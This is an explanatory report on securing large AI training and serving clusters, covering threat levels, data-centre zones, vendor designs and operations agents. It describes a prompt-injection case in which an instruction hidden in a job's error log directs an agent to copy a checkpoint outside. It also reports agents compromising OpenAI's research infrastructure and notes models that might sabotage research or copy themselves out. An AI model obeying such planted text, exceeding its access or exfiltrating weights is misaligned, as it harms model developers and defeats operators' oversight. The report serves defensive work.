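# Securing large-scale AI computing infrastructure: system design, division of duties and limits on automated agents

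## How large AI computing systems work and who runs them

A large AI computing system is a cluster of thousands of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, joined by fast networks and fed data from shared storage. Accelerators include graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies use these clusters to train and serve models. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, over weeks or months. Serving, or inference, loads the finished weights and answers users' requests. The weights are an obvious target for theft, since whoever copies them can run the model without paying for the training.

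Model developers seldom own the whole system. They rent machines from other companies, and AI agents (AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running commands) now help keep those machines running. Securing the system therefore largely means deciding which companies, people and programs may access which parts of it. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that AI data centres still lack established security standards and best practices specific to them.

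### The path of a training job

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes in unusual detail a training cluster of 63 servers, each with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The developer Upstage used the cluster to train a language model with 102 billion parameters. Sixty servers ran the training and three were spares.

A program called the scheduler assigns each job to machines. Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, queues large jobs and starts each one when enough machines are free. Kubernetes, which comes from the commercial cloud, keeps containers (packaged programs) running and adds copies as demand rises. Some sites run both. Isambard-AI, the UK's national AI supercomputer, uses Slurm for the largest jobs and Kubernetes for hosting models and handling sensitive data, according to *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues,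 2026). A training job needs all its machines at once, so Lablup's scheduler either assigns a 60-server job all 60 servers or keeps it waiting.

Once the job starts, the servers read the training data from storage, and each GPU works through its own share. At every step, the GPUs exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights that each has calculated from its share of the data. The next step can't begin until this exchange is finished. Inside a server or rack, this traffic runs over a very fast link such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and between racks it runs over InfiniBand or a specialised form of Ethernet. Delays grow with distance. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that on a Meta network spanning several buildings, delays are 7 times longer between neighbouring racks than within one rack, and 30 times longer between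 buildings.

The training job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the rest of the training state, so that a failure sets the run back hours rather than weeks. Upstage's run saved one about every 2 hours and 13 minutes in its main phase. The cluster's storage grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly from checkpoints. An attacker who gains access to that storage can steal the weights without breaking into a GPU.

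The fast networks get much of their speed from remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through the operating system. RDMA therefore also bypasses the operating system's usual barriers between tenants, the customers whose workloads run on an operator's machines. Watson and colleagues explain that on Isambard-AI, RDMA traffic is invisible to Kubernetes' network rules, so the team had to add a separate scheme in which the network cards and switches label each tenant's packets and block their delivery elsewhere.

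Administrators use a further network to manage the servers. Lablup reports that its cluster carries compute, storage and management traffic on three physically separate networks. In AI data centres generally, the management network connects to the baseboard management controller (BMC) in each server, a small processor that works independently of the operating system. Administrators can use the BMC to switch the server on and off, change how it boots and install new firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware. An intruder with the same access can do the same, and reinstalling the operating system may not remove what the intruder left behind.

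### The path of a user's request

Serving a model begins when a person types a question into an application, which sends it over the internet to the model's gateway. Guo and Tomlinson's reference design places the gateway in one of four zones. According to them, it routes requests to suitable servers, limits how many each customer may send, counts usage and filters content. Security staff often need it to log requests and answers as well.

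Behind the gateway, a group of accelerators holds a copy of the weights in memory and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The group also keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, so users' conversations sit in accelerator memory next to the weights. On Isambard-AI, users see a single address, behind which are three layers of software: vLLM runs the model, Ray spreads it over several machines, and KubeRay lets Kubernetes manage the whole deployment.

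Many applications also fetch documents or database records while the model generates its answer. The model then receives text from outside the cluster, possibly written by someone whom neither the developer nor the user knows.

### How these clusters differ from ordinary data centres

An ordinary web service runs on many largely independent servers, and when one breaks the others take over its load. Large AI workloads tolerate disruption less well. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, describe training as a long job that must survive faults and serving as a job that must stay fast as demand rises and falls, with both using the same accelerator clusters.

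Faults that are rare in a single component become routine in a large cluster. If each link between a server and a switch fails once every five years on average (about 43,800 hours), a cluster with 100,000 such links should see its first failure after roughly 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate and names OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta among the companies racing to build single training clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators. Salpekar and colleagues report that a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware-related failures accounted for 78% of the interruptions, with GPU memory the most common cause. For 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting everything takes up to 10 of those minutes, which leaves 8 for training, or 44% of the time. Their method restarts only the group of machines that contains the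 fault while the other groups keep running, which raises the share of time spent on training to 80%.

Hardware failures also affect serving, though on a smaller scale. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM experienced hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and that many of the faults needed repair by the vendor.

Frequent breakdowns affect security in two ways. First, a person or program needs standing permission to stop jobs, remove servers and restart jobs at any hour. Second, operators can mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault because faults happen all day.

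Operators sometimes rent out fractions of a single accelerator. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody properly clears an accelerator's memory between customers, the next customer may read data the previous one left there.

The variety of chips also adds work, because each family has its own drivers, firmware and security features. The families change quickly too. Google Cloud introduced four TPU systems in a single year, according to its recap *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026). A protection that a developer has tested on one chip may be missing or work differently on the next.

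### The companies, users and governments involved

The chip maker designs the accelerator and supplies the firmware and drivers that everything else depends on. The operator runs the data centre or cloud, including the power, the networks and usually the BMCs. The model developer is the operator's tenant, and it trains the model and owns the weights. An application builder pays the developer for access to the model and builds a product on it. The end user supplies the questions, which may contain private material. Governments write rules and guidance, and some are also owners and customers. Isambard-AI, for example, is a national facility whose staff built its model-hosting service for users including those of the UK's AI Security Institute.

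Real arrangements are less tidy than this. Five companies jointly operated Lablup's cluster: SK Telecom ran the cloud, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the scheduler, NVIDIA the hardware and VAST Data the storage. When loading the training data took more than eight hours instead of minutes, no single company's measurements explained why. The companies put their data on one timeline and found that 60 servers were together flooding the storage system with small, scattered reads. The fix cut the start-up time to under eight minutes. This was a performance fault, but an intruder who moved between layers would also leave evidence scattered across the companies' measurements. In other cases one company fills several roles, as Google does by designing TPUs, renting them out and training its own models on them.

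The parties also have reason to distrust one another. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way dilemma in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from theft and sabotage, and operators must protect the data centre from malicious code a tenant might bring in.

### Why agents have joined the administrators

Automatic restarts are older than AI agents. On one of Google Cloud's managed training services, software that detects a severe fault drains the bad server (stops new work from going there), puts the Slurm job back in the queue, then deletes and recreates the server. It skips the recovery if the job has already restarted a set number of times, and it logs every step. Lablup compared a simpler automatic retry with recovery by hand. Four of 12 chains of automatic retries (33%) ended in a running job, compared with a 12.5% success rate for manual recovery.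 Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. The sample of 12 chains is small, and in the failures the software kept retrying when fewer than 60 working servers were available, a shortage that retrying could not fix.

The hard part is identifying the type of failure. *Leto* (2026) cites one figure showing that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and a study of a 256-GPU cluster that put the share of failures a restart can fix at 73%. The rest need a reset, a repair or a new part. Unlike a fixed script, a language model can read logs, compare the failure with earlier ones and propose a cause. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that in early trials on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes.

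Some agents already act on the problems they find. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe an agent at Google that is the first to respond to alerts from live services and has worked on thousands of incidents. It repairs minor ones alone and asks a person to approve critical operations. At OpenAI, agents increasingly monitor training runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's own estimates that agents have a 79% success rate at monitoring runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models. That gap is a reason to judge an operations agent task by task. Shen and colleagues surveyed the research and found a broad agenda but no evidence that language models can replace infrastructure specialists.

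Agents can do damage with the same access that makes them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) discloses that on July 20, 2026 the company temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

### The example deployment

From here on, the example is an imagined system in which a model developer rents a GPU cluster from a specialised cloud company, called the training cloud. The rental is bare metal, which means the developer gets whole servers, with none of the training cloud's virtualisation software between its programs and the hardware. The developer runs Slurm on the servers, while the training cloud keeps control of the building, the networks and the BMCs. Bare metal is fast, but it gives the tenant more direct access to the firmware. Guo and Tomlinson note that a hostile tenant with full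 access to a server could plant code in the firmware that remains after the disk is replaced.

When training ends, the developer copies the weights to a second company, the serving cloud, which uses TPUs or another accelerator. Kubernetes runs the model there, and a gateway takes requests from application builders. The developer now depends on two operators, two kinds of chip and two sets of firmware. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a rating of GPU clouds, reprints a warning from one customer, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, that such companies "have limited cybersecurity". His remark is an opinion about the whole industry, not an assessment of any one provider.

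In the example, an operations agent looks after the training jobs. It reads logs and hardware alerts, decides whether a failed job needs a plain restart or different servers, and requeues it. AMD's *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* describes a more cautious arrangement, in which the agent diagnoses jobs from inside a container and a person submits them from a separate session.

### Five security terms

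Least privilege means that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google applies this rule to agents by giving each one its own identity and granting access on demand, so that no agent works with its developer's standing credentials. In the example, the operations agent is allowed to requeue the developer's jobs but not to open a checkpoint.

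Zero trust means that the system checks every request, no matter where in the network it comes from. When a training server requests a checkpoint from the storage system, the storage system verifies which job sent the request and whether that job is allowed to read the file, even though both machines are in the same data hall.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that protects data while the chip processes it, even from the machine's operator. Ordinary encryption protects data on disks and cables but leaves it exposed during processing. One example in cloud serving is Google's TPU 8tx, which combines TPU chips with AMD processors to offer what Google Cloud calls hardware-level confidential inference.

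Hardware or software uses attestation, a signed report, to prove what it is and what code it is running. The developer in the example sends its encrypted weights to the serving cloud and releases the key to a server only after that server's report shows the expected chip, firmware and software. The check is reliable only if the signing key inside the chip stays secret and the developer's list of acceptable versions is sound.

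Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material an AI system reads. They work because language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. An attacker might plant an instruction in a job's error log to copy the latest checkpoint to an outside address, then wait for the operations agent to read the log while investigating the failure. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attestation is All You Need* that identity checks do not catch this. An agent that a user starts on a shared cluster normally inherits all of that user's access, so a hijacked agent acts with valid credentials.

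## Deciding which attackers the design must withstand

Designers need to decide what a system must protect, and from whom, before they choose its security controls. A cluster that only has to keep out opportunistic criminals can run on ordinary commercial cloud services, but keeping out a foreign intelligence agency may require different buildings and chips.

### What there is to protect

Security engineers sort harm into losses of confidentiality (someone reads or copies what they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters it) and availability (the people who need it can't use it). For the example deployment, the main losses would be these:

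| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief runs the model without its safeguards | An attacker plants hidden behaviour or degrades the model | Serving stops, or training falls back to an older checkpoint |
| Training data | Costly or private data leaks | Poisoned examples shape the model | Training stalls |
| Research code and methods | A rival builds a comparable model sooner | Sabotaged code spoils experiments | Researchers stop work |
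| User data | Private conversations leak | Altered documents steer the model's answers | The application can't answer |
| Computing capacity | Outsiders learn what the developer is training | Intruders run their own jobs | Accelerators sit idle while the rent continues |

The weights get the most attention because they combine the results of all the other spending. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Running a stolen model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets because they fill terabytes, which take time to copy, and few employees need to read the whole file.

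Research methods are harder to contain. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The report has a separate five-level scale for research methods.

Protecting the integrity of models may matter more as AI takes over AI research. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, argues that a rival who has caught up has less reason to steal a model and more reason to sabotage one. She suggests that if research is moving fast enough, the victim might never regain the lost time.

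### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The upper three also require several independent layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

| Level | Attacker | Examples | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Not specified |
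| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Operations a top state can run more than 100 times a year | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful that such a state puts first | 8 |

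Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the SL5 attacker in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from the same task force. They assume an effort comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracked passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts helped rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for every class of attacker up to SL3 but feasible for states. A company moving from SL3 to SL4 therefore has to plan for attacks it may never have considered.

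These scores are expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The scale covers only theft of the weights, so the designer has to set separate targets for integrity and availability. A cluster could meet SL3 and still train on poisoned data or go offline for a week. Attackers also improve over time. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, cites figures showing that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If criminals with AI tools can now do what only states could do in 2024, SL3 has to include some defences that RAND reserved for SL4.

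### Where the laboratories stand

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, another outside assessment, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to SL2 credible. By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies broadly at SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run. It also limits outgoing bandwidth, but it enforces that limit in the network, while SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware.

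The essay also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The breach shows that a contractor's access can undo a company's other precautions, but it doesn't disprove the SL3 rating, because unauthorised use of a model is less serious than theft of its weights.

The companies' own statements are looser. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, but can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework's new standard for misuse risks, "Security Level 2+", adds protection against insiders and well-resourced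 non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. It covers nearly the same attackers as SL3.

Google and Anthropic both link higher security levels to more capable models. An earlier version of Google's framework called for Security Level 4 for models able to fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can automate or greatly accelerate top-level research in sensitive fields, including AI. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that recommendation alone.

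### Where an attacker can get in

A security level describes how strong the attacker is, but not how the attacker gets in. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft lists threats, mostly without estimating which attackers could carry out each one. Here is how those threats apply to the example, grouped by point of entry.

The gateway is open to anyone with an account. An attacker can send huge numbers of automated queries and train a cheaper imitation on the answers. This form of theft, known as distillation, does not require access to the weights. Repeated queries can also reveal what the model recognises and which inputs evade its controls. Other requests require so much computation that they slow or shut down the service. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging queries and answers as a first step towards detecting such activity.

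A hostile tenant sharing the hardware or networks may break out of its container or virtual machine into the host, or infer secrets from side channels such as timing and power use. It may also overload the power or cooling, or use a Rowhammer attack, in which rapid repeated access to one part of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring parts. Guo and Tomlinson cite research showing that Rowhammer attacks work on GPUs and can badly reduce a model's accuracy. Because the developer rents whole servers for training, it faces more risk from other tenants in the serving cloud if it shares machines there.

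Renting whole servers exposes a developer to attacks through firmware. Researchers have found baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that leak credentials, accept remote commands through insecure interfaces or give an intruder a route into the main server. Code planted in firmware can outlast a rental, so the developer also has to consider what the previous tenant could have left behind.

Attackers can use the supply chain to compromise hardware, software and data that the developer gets from others. Tampering with chips or servers in transit is the kind of attack a state might carry out, but ordinary criminals can also tamper with software. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious package called torchtriton into the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used training framework. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code on the sharing sites Hugging Face and GitHub. Pre-trained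 models and datasets from outside can be compromised in the same way.

An attacker on a link between sites can intercept traffic or impersonate one site to the other. Guo and Tomlinson discuss this risk for companies that train one model across several data centres. The example involves a simpler case, in which a copy of the finished weights travels from the training cloud to the serving cloud.

Insiders are employees, contractors and administrators who abuse their access or make mistakes with it. Guo and Tomlinson count agents among them because agents act autonomously inside the system. The threat analysis should therefore cover the operations agent alongside disgruntled administrators. Thiergart and colleagues likewise treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct insider threat, though their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

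One item on NIST's list, defective chips, involves no attacker. These chips sometimes return wrong arithmetic results without reporting an error, which can corrupt a training run much as a saboteur would. Checking the results helps against both. The draft leaves buildings, power, cooling and staffing to separate work, so a designer has to look elsewhere for threats such as bribery and break-ins. RAND's list includes many of them.

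### Who distrusts whom

Several of these attackers are also business partners. In the example, users, the developer and the operators face Guo and Tomlinson's three-way dilemma, in which each has something to fear from the other two.

Users fear that the developer will keep or misuse their conversations, and that an operator's administrators will read them from memory. The developer fears that users will distil the model or trick it into harmful acts, and that operators' staff who control the BMCs will steal the weights or quietly change the model. The operators run software they did not write. The developer could put malicious code in it, and users could attack or overload the machines by sending it requests.

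A measure that addresses one of these concerns can make another worse. Logging at the gateway helps the developer catch distillation, but it creates a record of users' private conversations. A TEE that hides the weights and prompts from the operator makes it harder for the operator to see whether a tenant is running something malicious, so the operator has to rely on limiting what the workload can reach. The developer's threat analysis should name the staff of both clouds as possible insiders, even though the developer neither hired nor vetted them.

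### The case against aiming too high

Higher security levels make work slower and less convenient, and RAND expects the sacrifice to be much greater at SL4 than at SL3. Its experts disagreed most about the measures that demand this sacrifice. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights through restricted software that makes copying difficult.

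Thiergart wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5, but concedes that extreme government-style secrecy, which splits information among small groups, would reduce their productivity too much. A slower company may also fall behind a careless one. Anthropic says it hasn't promised to carry out the industry-wide measures alone because the developers with the weakest protections would then determine the pace of development.

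Thiergart and colleagues answer that companies have to make some decisions years before the threat appears. A company can tighten its access rules in weeks, but it can't quickly build a facility that blocks electronic eavesdropping or add a security feature to a finished chip. Such features take years to develop, and customers can influence them only while the chip maker is still planning. The task force therefore wants laboratories to prepare now so that by 2028 or 2029 they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Researchers could work under lighter rules in the meantime. This largely answers the objection about speed but does less to answer the one about money, because a shielded building costs the same whether or not the company ever needs it.

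Nobody has yet published a good measurement of the productivity lost by using isolated networks. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much productivity would be lost, and it planned to put some serving systems into isolated environments soon. Its update gives no figure for the loss.

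State threats exceed what any single company can handle, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, ahead of every technical measure. Protecting weights, code and data with TEEs ranked fourth. For cost-effectiveness, a shared library of security resources ranked first and a specification for top-tier attack testing ranked second. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells such testing and helped design the interviews, so the second result deserves some caution. That commercial interest is less likely to have influenced the ranking of deterrence.

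### A target for the example

SL3 is the sensible minimum for both clouds. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system built to that level. SL2 is therefore too low for a developer that depends on the staff of two operators and on an agent.

Saving money by protecting the serving cluster less than the training cluster makes little sense for the released model, because both clouds hold its weights and a thief needs only one copy. The levels can differ for what only the training cloud holds, which includes the research code, the training data and unreleased models, some without safeguards. None of these has to be accessible to the public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for stronger protection of such internal models than of public ones. It therefore makes sense to plan the training cluster so that it can move to SL4, and to agree with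 the training cloud before signing on the hardware and building changes that would take.

The serving cloud is harder to raise to a higher security level because its gateway has to accept requests from the internet. RAND's SL5 benchmark exempts weights in production use from complete network isolation, and Thiergart lists as an open question whether serving can continue at SL5 at all. If the developer later trains a model whose theft would be catastrophic, it should keep that model off the serving cloud until that cloud also reaches the higher level, and offer customers a less capable model in the meantime.

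Integrity and availability need their own targets. In training, integrity comes first, because an undetected change ends up in every later copy of the model, while a crash loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. In serving, an outage affects customers immediately, so the developer should set a firm limit on downtime. It should also verify that the weights it loads for serving are the ones it trained.

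## Laying out the data centre: zones and published designs

After deciding which attackers to plan for, a designer divides the data centre so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. The usual method is to group machines into zones by function and restrict the connections between zones. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, SP 800-239, applies this method to AI.

### NIST's four zones

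Guo and Tomlinson took their zones from supercomputing. The same four appear in NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024), numbered SP 800-223.

| Zone | On a supercomputer | Added in an AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Servers on fast networks, running parallel jobs | Densely packed accelerators, with weights and users' conversations in their memory |
| Data storage | High-speed file systems for very large datasets | Cheaper bulk storage for raw text, images and video, and databases that models search while answering |
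| Access | Logins, web portals and data transfer | The model gateway and more links to outside data |
| Management | Job scheduler, configuration, identity and auditing | Far more monitoring, logging and compliance checking |

Legitimate traffic between the zones follows a few routes. Users' requests pass from the access zone to the computing zone, and training data and checkpoints move between computing and storage. Datasets arrive from outside through transfer servers in the access zone, where Guo and Tomlinson consider monitoring and logging essential. Some high-security sites also cap the speed of traffic in and out. The management zone connects to all the others to assign jobs, collect logs and control servers through their BMCs. Guo and Tomlinson describe these flows but don't specify which connections to block, so the designer has to write those rules.

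The access zone differs most from the supercomputer design. On a supercomputer, it mainly lets people log in and move their data. In an AI data centre, it also handles a constant stream of requests from outside applications. If a model looks up documents while it answers, the storage systems may also exchange data with outside systems all day.

Once the zones are laid out, an operator still has to choose the safeguards for each one. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft numbered SP 800-234, adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls for supercomputers. According to Delinea, which sells access-control software, it builds on the catalogue's moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls. AI data centres have no equivalent list yet, but Guo and Tomlinson plan to draw on both supercomputer documents when they develop one.

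In the meantime, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and recording where accelerator and management networks need extra or different controls. The high baseline suits the example better because NIST intends it for systems whose compromise would cause severe or catastrophic harm, and because the developer wants to be able to move its training cluster to SL4.

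### Why the gateway and management network carry the most risk

Judging by Guo and Tomlinson's analysis, the gateway is the most exposed part of the data centre, and the management network gives an intruder the most control. They don't rank the parts by risk themselves.

The gateway must accept text from strangers and pass it to machines that hold the weights. It has the ordinary weaknesses of a public interface, such as faulty login checks, forgotten interfaces and poor configuration, but its requests are also harder to authorize. A conventional service can check whether a user may open record 417 because the request specifies the record. With a model, however, a user can write a long, loosely worded prompt asking for anything the model can reach, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that the usual checks on individual records and functions are often inadequate. They call the gateway a critical chokepoint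 and note that it is sometimes placed in the computing zone, for example to serve agent-based applications. A designer who adds such an internal gateway should monitor it as closely as the public one.

The management network is harder to reach, but a break-in there does more damage. An intruder on one training server gets that server's share of a job, while an intruder on the management network can try the same attack on every server's BMC. Such attacks are practical. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits.

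### The limits of the NIST draft

The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves buildings, power, cooling, staffing, the site perimeter and the supply chain to separate work, although it lists supply-chain threats.

Guo and Tomlinson did not build the layout or test it against attacks, so their draft contains no evidence of how well the zones work in practice. Some of their advice is also too general to check. For instance, they recommend proper configuration and sufficient resources to help the access zone handle heavy traffic, but give no figures. They present their work as groundwork for the standards that the field still lacks.

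The July 2026 text is an initial public draft, and Guo and Tomlinson accepted comments on it until 25 September. A revision could change the details, so a buyer should check for a later version before citing the draft in a contract.

### Three designs from industry and research

Cloud companies and research centres have to turn zones like these into working systems. NVIDIA's *NCP Software Reference Guide* is a checklist of capabilities for cloud companies that rent out NVIDIA hardware. Watson and colleagues at the University of Bristol built and tested their design on Isambard-AI. Check Point's *AI Data Center & AI Factory Security Blueprint* comes from a company that sells security products.

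| Design | Layers covered | Isolation method | Published tests | What the buyer must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Servers, networks, Kubernetes and AI platform services | Separate virtual machines or whole servers, plus partitioned networks | Mainly function and speed | Storage, virtualisation software, hardening and monitoring |
| Watson and colleagues | Containers, fast network and model serving | Network labels tied to each container | Connection and speed tests, and one attempt at eavesdropping | HPE's Slingshot network, separate control servers and larger shared storage |
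| Check Point | Policies, applications, containers, clusters, hosts and GPUs | Layered security products, some running on network cards | None in the public summary | Compatible hardware, its own policies and independent testing |

#### NVIDIA's multi-tenant cloud

NVIDIA has published two versions of its design, and a buyer should ask which one a provider has followed. In the older version, last updated in November 2025, each tenant gets a private Kubernetes cluster made of virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* says that tenants never have direct access to the physical servers. The operator can save money by putting several tenants on one server, or it can reserve servers for a single tenant. Tenants can launch privileged containers that give them access to the underlying virtual machine, unless the operator blocks this.

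Under NVIDIA's *Performance Requirements*, the operator should also put the cluster's control servers and its GPU servers in separate private networks, and filter traffic between individual machines inside each one. Before a GPU passes from one virtual machine to another, the operator has to reset it, clean it and verify the result.

The older design doesn't fit the example's training cloud, which rents out bare metal. The 2026 guide covers both bare metal and virtual machines. According to NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, bare metal isolates a tenant best at the server level, because no other tenants share the machine and the operator has much less access. It also costs the most, partly because the operator has to clean the whole machine between tenants. NVIDIA calls sharing one server among several tenants inherently less secure and recommends avoiding it where possible.

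On bare metal, the operator has to separate tenants in the network rather than on the server. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes how the company's infrastructure software does this. On Ethernet, each server's data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, keeps each tenant's traffic in a separate virtual network and blocks it from management addresses. On InfiniBand, only servers that share a partition key can communicate. The software also reserves each NVLink group for one tenant. Tenants have no access to any baseboard management controller (BMC).

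These pages describe the separation but report no attempts to break it. NVIDIA (2026) has also published requirements for cloud companies that supply it with GPU capacity, and a test suite that covers as many of the requirements as possible. NVIDIA relies on self-grading and review for requirements that have no clear test. It also publishes a matrix that matches tests to requirements, so a buyer can see when to ask a provider for test results and when to ask for other evidence. Passing a test is still limited evidence, since a feature can work as specified and fail under attack.

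#### Bristol's shared supercomputer

Watson and colleagues offer more direct evidence, but for only one type of machine. Several of them work for HPE, which makes it. To label each tenant's RDMA traffic, the team adapted an earlier method that works as follows:

1. A user marks a job as needing isolation, and a service reserves a numeric label for it.
2. When Kubernetes starts one of the job's containers, a plugin gives the container permission to use the fast network under that label only.
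3. The plugin ties the permission to the container's network namespace, the part of the operating system that determines which network connections the container sees. Programs inside the container can't change the namespace's identity.
4. The network card adds the label to every outgoing packet, and the switches deliver packets only to destinations with the same label.

The team first confirmed that two containers with the same label could communicate, on one server and across two. When they changed one container's label, the two could no longer communicate. They then gave a third container the label and permission number of one of the others and tried to eavesdrop, but this failed because the third container had the wrong namespace. The team calls this a preliminary penetration test, and a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the design would stop a skilled attacker.

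The evidence on speed is stronger. The labels added no meaningful delay. Kubernetes itself added about 0.9 microseconds to small messages that otherwise took 2.2 microseconds, while large transfers still reached the network's full 200 gigabits per second. In a serving test with a 405-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, the isolated system produced about three times as much text per second as the centre's usual configuration. The team says it had inadvertently optimised its own set-up, so the gain didn't come from isolation and the comparison can't be used to measure how much isolation slows the system.

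Watson and colleagues also list serious weaknesses. Jobs that use the fast network run under a Kubernetes setting that gives them broad access to the host server, which the team says undermines the intended isolation. The servers that run tenants' jobs also run the Kubernetes control plane, the software that decides what runs where. NVIDIA's requirements for managed Kubernetes prohibit this. The system depends on a device manager, originally written for farming equipment, whose project has been inactive for more than a year. Each network card can hold only three of the permissions, which limits how many isolated containers a server can run.

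The project's layout for sensitive medical data places the computing in an isolated cluster with no direct public connection. Requests reach that cluster through a proxy in a separate access network, which also stores the approved container images. A developer could use the same arrangement on hardware other than HPE's.

#### Check Point's vendor blueprint

Check Point's blueprint is for organisations that build AI data centres on their own premises. It proposes protection at every layer from applications to GPUs, with some of Check Point's security functions running on NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs, which are processors on the network card. Moving security work there makes sense because it frees the server's main processors and can keep the controls out of a tenant's reach. Check Point promises low delay in its public summary but gives no measurements or attack results. A buyer should treat the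 blueprint as a list of products to evaluate and ask Check Point for this evidence.

#### Using the designs together

In the example, the developer can combine NIST's zones, NVIDIA's requirements and Bristol's tests. The zones provide a map for both clouds. NVIDIA's requirements are specific enough to copy into the contract with the training cloud. Many of them specify a result rather than a product, so they also suit much of the contract with the serving cloud, even though it uses other accelerators. Bristol's connection tests show how the developer can check the separation for itself.

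### Placing the example's components in zones

The developer can work out its layout in four steps.

1. **Draw the four zones separately for each cloud, and mark who controls each part.** In the training cloud, the management zone has two owners. The operator controls the BMCs and network switches, and the developer controls Slurm and its own logs.

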